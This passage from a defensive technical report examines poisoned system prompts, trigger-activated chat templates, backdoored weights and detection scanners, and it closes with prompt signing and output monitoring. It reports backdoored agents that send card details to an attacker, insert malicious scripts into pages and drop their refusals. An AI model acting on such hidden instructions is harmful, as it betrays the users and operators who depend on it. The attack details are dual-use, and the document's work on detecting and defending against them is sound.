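CodeWall says only that an attacker could have altered the prompts, and there is no report that anybody did. It notified McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says that an investigation found no evidence of anybody accessing client data, but it does not mention prompts. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026) judges the vulnerability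 credible but the claimed scope not fully supported by evidence. CodeWall's claim that the prompts were writable is plausible, but the company sells this kind of testing.

CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs, but that depends on whether the operator records changes to its database. If it does, it can check those records to see who changed a prompt and when.

### What a poisoned system prompt can do

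The incidents reveal little about how precisely an attacker can control a model's answers by editing its prompt. Guo and Cai tested several ways of doing this, all on unmodified models.

The simplest way to poison a system prompt is to add a direct instruction. In one task, the model had to score the emotion in a sentence from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). An attacker can tell the model to lower every score by a fixed amount or to judge sentences more harshly, though the second instruction gives less control over the size of the error.

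Attackers can also poison a system prompt with false examples. Many system prompts include a few sample questions and answers to show the model what the operator wants. If the samples give low scores to cheerful sentences about the weather, the model will tend to score similar sentences too low. The error can also spread within a conversation. If the attacker first asks about a picnic on a sunny day and gets a low score, a later sentence about a picnic may score too low even if it doesn't mention the weather. To spread the error this way, the attacker must send messages in the same conversation as the victim, which many applications would not allow.

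The least obvious method is to include worked examples that reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. For example, a prompt might show that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. A model that copies this reasoning will output that 7.18 is greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. A reviewer who checked only the prompt's answers would find nothing wrong.

Guo and Cai used five models. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 answer directly. Guo and Cai classed the other three, GPT-4o and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1, as reasoning models, though that is an unusual label for GPT-4o. The tasks were scoring emotion, classifying spam, finding vulnerabilities in code, answering logic questions and comparing decimals.

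| Method | Tested on | Result | Messages affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | All five models, all five tasks | Highly effective throughout | Nearly all |
| False examples | GPT-4o and the larger DeepSeek-R1; emotion, spam and decimals | Effective, especially on decimals and in continuing conversations | Those that resemble the examples |
| Faulty worked reasoning | All five models; code, logic and decimals | Effective on models that answer directly, moderately so on large reasoning models, weak on the smaller DeepSeek-R1 | Those that call for the same method |

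Direct instructions probably worked so well because they were clear, easy to carry out and broke none of the model's rules. The large reasoning models often derived the correct steps, noted that the faulty examples conflicted with them and hesitated over the final answer. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 also resisted, but according to Guo and Cai, this was often because it couldn't follow the poisoned examples.

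They also tested whether users could protect themselves by asking the model to reason step by step. With DeepSeek-V3, a general request didn't help. Such a request doesn't specify a method, and the poisoned prompt has already supplied a bad one. On decimals, the attack failed only when the user spelled out the correct procedure. On code, the faulty reasoning still had a strong effect even when the user listed the kinds of vulnerability to look for. Few users could protect themselves this way, since anyone who can write out the whole procedure has less need for the assistant.

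Guo and Cai graded each attack as highly effective, partly effective or not effective, but gave no success rates. "Highly effective" could mean that 70% of answers were wrong or that 99% were, so their results can't be compared directly with the measured rates for weight backdoors. They also claim in their abstract that poisoning weakens systems that retrieve documents to support their answers, but they report no experiment on this.

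### How a poisoned chat template works

A poisoned system prompt normally affects every conversation, so anyone who uses the application has a chance of noticing. A poisoned chat template can hide its instructions until a trigger appears. Fogel and colleagues built such templates for GGUF files, the common format for compressed models. Let m be a conversation, T(m) the text that the original template produces from it, and p the attacker's hidden instruction. The poisoned template T′ then produces

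T′(m) = p + T(m)  if the user's latest message contains the trigger,

T′(m) = T(m)  otherwise,

where + means that p goes in front, ahead of the operator's own system prompt. Models learn to treat text in that position as authoritative.

Unless the trigger is present, a poisoned template gives the model exactly the same text as the clean one, so no number of tests without the trigger can distinguish the two. Reading the template can reveal the change, but the malicious part took fewer than ten lines in files that may run to hundreds. Backdoored weights, by contrast, only approximate the original model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, so a sensitive enough comparison might detect a difference.

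The researchers tested 18 open-weight models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and 500 with the poisoned one, both with and without the trigger, which was an ordinary phrase that a user might type. The models' average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no trigger, but 15% with the poisoned template and the trigger. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, one model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia.

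The trigger alone or the poisoned template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. Any difference must come from the trigger's wording or from variation between runs, because the dormant template doesn't change the text.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include the attacker's link in its answer. The link appeared in about 90% of triggered answers when it was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the answer's formatting, and 67% when it was encoded. No untriggered answer contained a link. The results were similar across four programs for running these models.

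More capable models were often easier to exploit. Among the Llama models, the visible link appeared in 39% of triggered answers from the smallest and in all 200 from the largest. The largest model's accuracy also fell from 97% to 0.2% in the first experiment. Fogel and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, but acknowledge that they have not shown it to be the cause. The pattern has exceptions, since Qwen3-4B still answered 68% of triggered questions correctly while smaller models did much worse.

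### Agents with a poisoned template

A wrong answer or bad link does harm only if someone believes or clicks it, but an agent can act on a hidden instruction directly. Fogel and colleagues ran browser-use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, on a poisoned model and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop with invented card details. The trigger was text that appears on a normal checkout page, so neither the attacker nor the customer had to type anything unusual. In all four trials, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In three other trials, which never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

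Their second demonstration used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. After a developer's ordinary request triggered the backdoor, the agent did the work and also inserted a link to the attacker's script into the web page it was building. The script would run in the browser of anyone who opened the page. In five trials without the trigger, the agent produced clean code. These demonstrations involved very few trials, but they show that the harm can reach people who have never used the model.

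The researchers then ran 3,868 episodes on two benchmarks. AgentDojo tests agents on office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and Agent Security Bench covers ten roles in fields such as finance and healthcare. On AgentDojo, agents achieved the attacker's goal without the trigger in at most 0.8% of episodes.

| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, triggered | Agent Security Bench, original template and no trigger |
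|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 83.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 33.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 15.8% | 6.2% |

The last column matters most for GPT-OSS-20B, which often chose the attacker's tool on Agent Security Bench even with a clean template. About half of the attack's apparent successes against this model would have occurred without the backdoor, which adds only about 16 percentage points to the success rate.

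Qwen3-8B's low rates do not show that it recognised and refused the attack. In 46% of the failed attacks on AgentDojo, the model's written reasoning dealt only with the user's task. In another 28% it reached its length limit before acting, and in 15% it got the attacker's account number wrong. Fogel and colleagues expect a better-prepared attack to close much of the gap, but they did not test this.

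The attack was also easier to notice on AgentDojo than in the demonstrations. When the backdoor was triggered, Mistral-8B's completion rate for user tasks fell from 35% to 16%, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 54% to 34%. A failed task may make a user suspicious, although these models failed so often without the trigger that one more failure might not stand out.

Defences against prompt injection were of little use. On AgentDojo, marking off outside data so that the model would not mistake it for instructions made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction was never part of that data. On Agent Security Bench, two similar defences reduced Mistral-8B's rate only from 83% to 79% and 82%. A third reduced it to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. All of these defences change the prompt, and none checks whether the agent should be allowed to make a particular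 tool call.

### Who inspects the templates

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site scanned the files for known malware, unsafe data formats and other vulnerabilities, but raised no warning because a poisoned template is plain text with no malicious program to find. Sandboxing prevents a template from running harmful code on the user's machine, but it doesn't stop the template from adding a sentence to the prompt.

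The researchers reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system and that it would make no immediate changes, but would consider the issue in future. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer, said that users were responsible for reviewing the models they download.

Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing each template with the developer's original and scanning for templates that check the user's message for particular words and then add a system instruction. Such a scan would have caught the files they tested, but an attacker who expected it could disguise the code. They also suggest using templates to make models safer. Combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, a protective template raised the refusal rate for jailbreak attempts by about 12 percentage points on average, but this does not help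 against a hostile supplier of templates.

The best evidence on whether attackers already use poisoned templates comes from the data-analysis company Splunk. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson surveyed the GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, when the site listed 156,838 of them. His scanner downloaded only the start of each file, which contains the template. Removing duplicates and irrelevant differences left roughly 50 distinct chat templates worth inspecting. He looked in particular for embedded templates that differed from the one shown on the model's web page, and found only differences that were stylistic or structural, or that reflected the needs of different programs. He concluded that template poisoning was a plausible risk that nobody appeared to be exploiting.

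This is reassuring, but it describes one website in one month. By April, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files and 3,130 distinct templates there. The survey may have used different definitions, so comparing its counts with theirs doesn't show how much it missed. The survey's main test also assumes that the template on the web page is trustworthy.

Other files around the model can be poisoned too. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, examined wrappers, the scripts that prepare a model's input and process its output. In their attack, the malicious behaviour required both a modified wrapper and a configuration file, which makes it harder to find by inspecting either file alone. The wrapper altered the model's answer after the model had generated it. They tested this on fifteen models with the weights, training data and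 system prompt unchanged. In their design, the attacker must also supply a secret key on the machine where the wrapper runs, which makes the attack harder to carry out than publishing a file.

An external validator has to check the model's answer last, after the wrapper has altered it. A validator that runs before the wrapper will approve text that the user never sees.

### How poisoned instructions compare with backdoored weights

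| | Backdoored weights | Poisoned system prompt | Poisoned chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Influence over training data, write access to the weights, or a copy that others download | Write access to the prompt or to the software that handles it | A model file that others download |
| Can a person read the change? | No | Yes | Yes, but few people open the template |
| How to undo it | Replace the weights with a trusted copy | Restore the approved prompt | Replace the template and keep the weights |
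| Who is exposed | Everyone who runs the altered model | Every user of the application | Everyone who runs the file with its own template |

Fogel and colleagues also compare the threats, and class a poisoned system prompt as one that does not survive reloading the model. That is true if the attacker changes only the copy in memory or intercepts messages on their way to the model. But if the attacker changes the stored prompt, as CodeWall says was possible with Lilli, restarting the application would load the poisoned text again. They also assume that the attacker must control the deployment, but people may install an application that already contains a malicious prompt.

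A single prompt edit can affect many people at once. The change to Grok's prompt took effect on a major social network within hours, and according to CodeWall, Lilli serves a firm with more than 43,000 employees. Weights and templates usually spread more slowly, as people download them, but they can reach many unconnected organisations. They are also harder to recall. xAI could correct its prompt centrally, but a publisher who discovered a poisoned model file would have to ask users to replace it, as AWS did with a faulty extension. Restoring the original does not undo a payment or retrieve leaked data.

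Poisoned instructions also leave better evidence than backdoored weights. If an operator logs the full text that enters the model after the template has run, the log will contain the attacker's instruction in readable form each time it takes effect. If the weights are backdoored, the only trace of the attack in the log would be the trigger.

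## Checking weights and prompts before they are used

An operator can check for altered weights and prompts before the model handles real requests. The checks work best in a fixed order because each relies on the one before it. For example, the operator needs to know whose signature to expect before verifying it, and which model is the original before comparing weights against it.

| Step | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
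|---|---|---|
| Establish the origin | Who made the model, what they based it on and who has changed it since | Whether those people are honest |
| Verify the signature | The files are the ones the signer signed | Whether the signer's model was clean |
| Compare with the declared original | Which weights and settings differ | Why they differ, and whether the original was clean |
| Scan for backdoors | If the scan finds a working trigger, the model has a backdoor | Whether a model that passes has one anyway |
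| Fix and log the prompt | The model receives the approved instructions | Whether the approved instructions are sound |

### Origin, signatures and manifests

Someone other than the developer may have fine-tuned a model file in a public library, and a volunteer may have compressed it. The operator should identify everyone who worked on the file, including the developer, and record what each claims to have changed. The operator should get the developer's official address and public key from somewhere other than the page that offers the file. Tanveer mentions a Cisco tool, the Model Provenance Kit, which works out which model a file descends from by examining its metadata, how it splits text into tokens, and fingerprints derived from its weights. This can expose a false claim about ancestry, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, since a backdoored copy of Llama would still be correctly identified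 as a descendant of Llama.

The next step is to check whether anyone has changed the files since the publisher released them. A cryptographic hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string called a digest. Changing one weight changes the digest, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest. However, an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the digest printed beside it. The publisher can address this by adding a digital signature, which is made by signing the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed it.

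Large models come as many files, so the publisher signs a manifest that lists each file and its digest. The operator verifies the signature, recomputes each digest, and rejects the model if any file is missing, added or changed. The manifest should cover the chat template, the configuration files and any scripts that handle the model's input or output, since an attacker can poison any of them without touching the weights.

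The developer's signature covers the full-size weights, so operators can't use it to verify a compressed version that a volunteer made from them. Those who need a compressed model can avoid this problem by downloading the signed originals and compressing them in-house.

### An altered checkpoint that the manifest caught

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, who had earlier built the poisoned chat templates, tested such a verifier in *BADENGRAM* (2026). They used a backdoored version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters. The model has a gated memory, a large table of learned values. The last few tokens of the text determine which entries the model retrieves, and a gate controls how strongly those entries affect its internal signals. The researchers altered only the six arrays of weights that process the retrieved values, leaving the table and the main network unchanged. These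 arrays hold 0.019% of the model's parameters.

This was enough to disable many of the model's refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the altered model complied with 47.8% when the trigger was present and 0.9% when it was absent. On another set, with separate training and testing, the rates were 64% and 0%. The altered model answered 84 of 100 harmless factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference too small for an ordinary acceptance test to detect.

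The verifier accepted the signed original and rejected the altered checkpoint, identifying exactly the six changed arrays. The rejection was expected, since any change to a file alters its digest. Verification also needs to cover every part of the model. Engram, the design this kind of memory is based on, lets operators store the memory table separately from the rest of the model, often under looser access controls. An operator who verified only the main network, or only the main network and the table, would have approved the backdoored model.

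Fogel and colleagues list what their verifier can't detect: a model that was malicious when its publisher signed it, a compromise of the signing or build system, and changes made after the check. The second is close to their own attack scenario, in which the attacker can rewrite and re-sign the distributed files. If the operator accepts any valid signature, such an attacker needs only his own key, so the operator should accept only a particular publisher's key. That still doesn't help if the attacker controls the publisher's release process, as happened with Amazon's coding extension, because a signature from that process would have been valid.

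Changes made after the check are easier to prevent. The operator can verify the files on the machine that will run them, immediately before loading, and store them where the application can't modify them.

### Comparison with the original weights

If a publisher claims to have copied a model without changing it, every array should match the original exactly, and any unexplained difference is a reason to reject the file. Fogel and colleagues compared the clean and altered files from their own attack by hashing each array and all the metadata. In a GGUF file the metadata includes the chat template, so the same comparison would also reveal a poisoned template.

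The comparison is harder to interpret when the publisher says that the model has been fine-tuned, because the weights ought to differ. Tanveer looked for unusually concentrated changes. An array of weights consists of rows, and for each row i he measured the size of its change, dᵢ, as the length of the difference between the original row and the new one. He then calculated

zᵢ = (dᵢ − mean of d) / (standard deviation of d)

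and flagged rows with a z-score above 3. A second test looked for changes that mostly point in one direction, which suggests a narrow edit.

These tests can find edits that barely affect ordinary behaviour. The backdoored Phi-2 had a maximum z-score of 226, even though its most likely next token had matched the original's at every position tested. Tanveer also reproduced an editing technique designed to leave the model's internal signals almost unchanged, and the edit still produced a z-score of about 32.

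But harmless changes can look just as suspicious. Tanveer compared three models derived from the same version of Llama-3.2-3B:

| Model | Arrays changed | Highest z-score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly edited backdoor | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Backdoor trained on poisoned data | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tune | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

The test could not distinguish the poisoned model from the harmless one. Comparing a model's weights with those of its base model is still useful for checking the publisher's account of the fine-tuning. If the publisher claims to have fine-tuned every layer but only three arrays have changed, the operator should find out why.

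An attacker who knows about the test can try to keep every change below the threshold. Tanveer ran nine attacks restricted this way, and none produced the complete payload. This suggests that evading the comparison makes an attack less effective, but nine runs with limited budgets are weak evidence about a more persistent attacker.

These checks all require a trustworthy original. If the operator gets the "original" from the same compromised account, the two files may match because both contain the backdoor. If the developer trained on poisoned web pages, there may be no clean version to compare with, and a match shows only that the operator has the same backdoored model as everyone else. Thompson's compiler had the same problem, since the official binary was the one he had tampered with.

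### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

Scanning is meant for cases where the operator has no trusted original, or can't explain how the model differs from it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files, with no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or payload. It relies on findings that models backdoored with poisoned data tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and that the trigger has unusual effects on their internal signals.

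**Extracting memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then generates a message itself, often reproducing text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, which gave 6,120 outputs. The outputs resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the training examples they matched most often all contained the trigger.

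If the trigger appears in many of the poisoned examples, it should recur in the leaked text. The scanner removes duplicates and standard wording, then groups similar outputs by comparing fragments of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. The strings from the largest group become the candidate triggers. Biologists use a similar method, called motif discovery, to find recurring patterns in DNA.

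To score the candidate strings, the scanner splits them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a set of ordinary prompts, and measures three effects.

The first effect concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. Suppose a candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N. If A(i, j) is the average attention from token i to token j, the scanner calculates

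a = Σ A(i, j) / [X(N − X)],

summing over every prompt token i and every candidate token j. A low value of a suggests that the model is processing the candidate separately from the prompt.

The second effect is a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next. If it assigns probability p(v) to each possible token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

The prompt "Write a poem about joy" allows many openings, so H is high. If the trigger forces a fixed reply, H falls almost to zero. The third effect is the divergence between the model's outputs with and without the candidate trigger, which should be large if the trigger is real.

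The scanner combines these three measurements into one score and, according to Microsoft, returns a ranked list of likely triggers. A tester can then try them and see what the model does.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, which makes a backdoor easier to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model they tested this on, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of incomplete triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words other than the trigger could elicit the harmful response in the backdoored models it examined.

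### What the scanner can miss

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it recovered working triggers across several types of backdoor and fine-tuning methods. Microsoft describes the false-positive rate as low, but its announcement gives no figure. Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed reply. With more realistic payloads, such as insecure code, the changes in attention and entropy are weaker, because the model must still read the rest of the prompt to write something relevant and many different outputs would serve the attacker.

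The method also depends on the model leaking the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that activated when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated it. The experiment sampled short texts with one setting and did not run the full scanner, so it may understate how much the model would leak. But a trigger defined by meaning can be expressed in many ways, so there may be no recurring string for the second step to isolate. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers with other methods that assume the payload is known. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

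Tanveer's comparison of three Llama models included a simplified leak test inspired by the scanner. The model trained on poisoned data output its payload in 31 of 39 generated texts, but never its trigger. The directly edited model output neither. This is expected because an attacker who edits weights need not train on poisoned examples, so the model may have none to memorise. Lazarus, which repurposes a few dormant neurons, might escape detection for the same reason. A trigger based on input length also contains no string to leak.

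### What a scanner's verdict is worth

Tanveer's own scanner, Neural Sentinel, shows how hard it is to turn a scan into a decision. It tries rare and special tokens from the model's vocabulary, looks for unusual internal signals, and places promising tokens in realistic conversations. It then searches the output for attempts to act, such as running a program or downloading a file, but doesn't carry them out. It labels the model BACKDOORED if it finds a serious attempt, SUSPICIOUS if the evidence is weaker, and CLEAN if there is no evidence.

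In a test of 22 models, the scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models BACKDOORED and the fifth SUSPICIOUS. It also labelled all 17 clean models SUSPICIOUS rather than CLEAN, because rare tokens often produce odd signals even in a clean model.

Suppose an operator believes, before scanning, that 1% of the models it might download have backdoors. The figure is only for illustration, since nobody knows the true one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backdoor B after a verdict v is

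P(B | v) = 0.01 × P(v | B) / [0.01 × P(v | B) + 0.99 × P(v | clean)].

If the scanner performed exactly as it did in the test, 1,000 downloaded models would give these results:

| Verdict | Backdoored models (10) | Clean models (990) | Probability of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACKDOORED | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| SUSPICIOUS | 2 | 990 | 0.2% |
| CLEAN | 0 | 0 | Can't be calculated |

The 100% depends on the scanner never raising a false alarm, and 17 clean models are far too few to establish that. A scanner that wrongly labelled 16% of clean models BACKDOORED would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 17 in a row. At that rate, it would flag about 160 of the 990 clean models along with the eight backdoored ones, so the probability that a flagged model was actually backdoored would be only about 5%. For that probability to reach 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to be below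 about 0.09%. Demonstrating a rate that low would require testing more than 3,300 clean models without a false alarm.

A SUSPICIOUS verdict actually lowers the probability of a backdoor, from 1% to 0.2%, because every clean model received it and most backdoored ones didn't. This assumes the scanner catches 80% of backdoors. With only five examples, the true rate could be as low as 34%, in which case the probability would fall only to about 0.7%. An operator who investigated every SUSPICIOUS model would have to investigate 992 of the 1,000, so the verdict does little to narrow the search.

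Even these ranges are too generous, because the 22 models were not a fresh, independent sample. Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on some of the same models, and some of the backdoored models were variants of each other. He changed the rules after seeing errors such as a false alarm over a harmless tutorial. He calls the set a development cohort and does not claim that the results measure accuracy on new models. The scanner also gives its strongest verdict only for attempted actions, so it could rate a backdoor that only gave false answers as SUSPICIOUS at most.

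A BACKDOORED verdict is still more useful than one would expect from the 5%, because it comes with evidence an investigator can check. In one modified model, the scanner found a token that made the model ask to open Notepad. An investigator can enter the same token in that model and in a clean copy. If only the suspect model asks to open Notepad, the scanner's error rate hardly matters. When a model passes, the scanner provides no comparable evidence.

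### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

Better scanners may reduce these errors, but some backdoors would evade any practical scanner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain classifiers. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to be able to turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

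In their definition, honest training produces a classifier h that answers 1 or −1. The attacker's training produces a classifier h′ and a secret key k. Given any input x, the key lets him compute a nearby input x′ for which

h′(x′) = −h′(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h′ from h without the key. An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, the usual standard in cryptography. The weaker version of the definition covers testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers, and the stronger version covers testers who can read every weight.

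Their first construction meets the weaker version and works for any classifier. The attacker adds a component that changes the classifier's answer when the input contains a valid digital signature. Without the private key, finding an input that activates the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes only that secure signatures exist, as most internet security does. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one, so a filter that blocks every trigger observed so far won't stop the next. The proof doesn't cover a tester who opens the model and looks for the added component.

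The second construction meets the stronger version, but only for particular training methods. One of them, random Fourier features, first draws random numbers that determine which patterns the classifier responds to, then fits the classifier to the data. The attacker uses the correct data and follows this procedure exactly, except that he replaces the random numbers with others that look random but have a structure he knows. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that detecting this would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which cryptographers believe is intractable. They gave a similar construction for networks with a single hidden layer, based on a different hard problem. Even a tester with the weights, the training data and the random numbers could not find the backdoor efficiently.

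The second proof doesn't apply directly to modern language models, which have many layers and are trained differently. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that how far such results carry over depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Someone who edits the weights can hide it cryptographically. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, aiming for a backdoor that testers can't activate even with full access to the weights.

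Someone who only poisons the training data can't do this, provided the secret condition affects training solely through the labels, meaning which examples show the payload. Kaneko's argument is short. Let V(x) be 1 if input x should activate the backdoor and 0 otherwise, and let S be the attacker's labelled examples. After training, one can find out whether the model has learned to treat x as a trigger by running it and checking for the payload. The function

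h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S produces the payload on x, and 0 otherwise

is therefore a good approximation of V whenever the attack works. Ordinary training has learned the secret condition from S. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model either.

Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model identified triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither did better than chance. The attacker's model had partly memorised its training examples without learning the rule behind them.

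This is encouraging, but it assumes that the defender has representative examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. Before deployment, an operator usually has none. Kaneko also tried generating them with an existing search method. This worked almost as well as true labels when the trigger was one string, or two that had to appear together, and took more examples as the number of strings rose. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach the required accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search was also given the output the attacker wanted, which an operator normally wouldn't know.

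Comparing weights with a trusted original can reveal a backdoor that no scanner could find, because editing a cryptographic backdoor into published weights changes the file's digest. The comparison doesn't help if a dishonest developer built in the backdoor from the start, since the original contains it too. For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the developer followed the procedure. This suits a customer who rents computing power, but it is little help to one who downloads a finished model. They also showed that the signature-based backdoor can survive retraining. They conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted source must assume it may contain a backdoor.

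### Approving and signing the system prompt

The operator should keep the system prompt in a version control system, which records every change with its author and time and can restore any earlier version. Implicit prompts, such as text the application adds to each user's message, belong there too. If they are stored only in the application's code or database, nobody will review them as instructions.

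Two-person approval prevents anyone from putting a change into use alone, but only if the software that deploys the prompt enforces it. xAI had a review process when somebody altered Grok's instructions, and that person bypassed it. If the deployment software had rejected any text that a second person hadn't approved, the change would have required an accomplice, a stolen account or control of the software.

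The two people who approve a prompt's wording may still misjudge its effect. Reviewers should check the reasoning in any worked examples as well as the answers. It also helps to run the old and new prompts on the same questions and read the answers that change. This will catch a broad change in behaviour, but it can miss an instruction about one company or customer if no question touches on it.

To protect a prompt after approval, the approval system signs the text, and the application verifies the signature each time it loads the prompt. With this check, an intruder who could rewrite the prompts in the database for McKinsey's Lilli could not have made the application accept the altered prompts without the signing key. The key must therefore be kept where neither the database nor the application can access it. The verification code and the public key also need protection, since an intruder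 who can replace either can make the application accept any prompt.

The signature should cover the application's name and a version number as well as the prompt's text. Otherwise an attacker could reinstate an old prompt that the operator had withdrawn because of a flaw, or move a permissive prompt from an internal tool to a public one, and the signature would still be valid. The application can prevent this by refusing any prompt that is meant for another application or is older than the current version.

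### Checking the text the model receives

The chat template runs after the application has verified the prompt, so it can add text to a signed prompt before the prompt reaches the model. The operator therefore needs to check the rendered text, which is the complete text the model receives after the template has run.

One way is to render every request twice. Let s be the approved system prompt, m the rest of the conversation, and T₀ a copy of the template that the operator has read and stored separately. If r is the text on its way to the model, the application sends it only if

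r = T₀(s, m).

A poisoned template makes the two texts differ only when the trigger is present, so the application blocks only those requests. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger. A single comparison before deployment would be much weaker because it probably wouldn't include the trigger.

Both renderings must use the same date, retrieved documents and tool descriptions, or harmless differences will block legitimate requests. The comparison must also happen after the last software that can change the text. It is simpler to ignore the template that came with the model and always use the trusted copy, but the operator must then make sure that the program running the model doesn't also apply its own template. If an outside company hosts the model, that company assembles the final text on its own machines, so the operator can check only what it sends to the company.

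The check authenticates only the instructions, so it doesn't detect prompt injection or triggers for backdoored weights. A malicious sentence in an e-mail or web page, for example, appears in both renderings, so the texts match.

The application should log the rendered text, the prompt version, and the digests of the weights and template. It must be able to add to the log but not alter existing entries, or an intruder could remove the evidence. Because the log will contain customers' messages, the operator also has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept. If a prompt is later found to be poisoned or the weights backdoored, the operator can use the log to find the requests that involved them and review what the model did.

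## What an output check can and cannot guarantee

Even if checks before deployment miss a backdoor, a check on the model's output can still guarantee some things, depending on what it has to decide. For example, a program can determine with certainty whether a refund exceeds £50, but not whether a paragraph carries a hidden message. Computer scientists have proved versions of this limit.

### What the guidance asks for

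*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends treating the model like any other user and validating whatever it sends to the systems behind the application. It also lists more specific measures, which offer very different degrees of protection.

With parameterised database queries, the programmer writes each command in advance with blanks for values, and the database receives the model's values separately, so it never runs them as commands. This works whatever the model outputs, even if the model is backdoored. It doesn't help if the model writes the whole command. OWASP describes such an application, in which a user asks for a query that deletes every table. Because the command itself is harmful, something else has to decide whether to allow it.

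Encoding the output for a web page is similarly dependable, because the browser then displays any malicious script as text instead of running it. Logging and monitoring are weaker, since they may reveal an attack only after it has succeeded.

OWASP presents these measures as ways to reduce risk and doesn't promise that they will contain a compromised model. It covers supply chains, poisoned models and misinformation in separate entries. An operator that follows all the advice on output handling has protected its browsers and databases, but it still hasn't checked whether a reply is true or whether a refund is justified.

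The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly advises operators to treat model output as untrusted input. It recommends checking the output's structure, data types and permitted range, or having a person review it. In the shop's case, these checks could confirm that a refund request has a valid order number and a permitted amount, but not that the parcel is missing. The NIST taxonomy instead helps identify the attacks that controls have to withstand.

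### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it when it is about to break one. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Such a monitor can base its decisions on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do next or would have done with different inputs.

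Let σ be a complete run of the program and σ[1..i] its first i steps. A monitor can enforce a rule only if, for every forbidden run σ, there is some i such that

σ[1..i] followed by τ is forbidden, for every possible continuation τ.

In other words, a forbidden run must go wrong at some definite point, after which nothing can put it right. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Some rules for the shop's assistant qualify and others don't:

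| Rule | Safety property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above £50 without a manager's approval | Yes | The monitor can recognise the forbidden payment |
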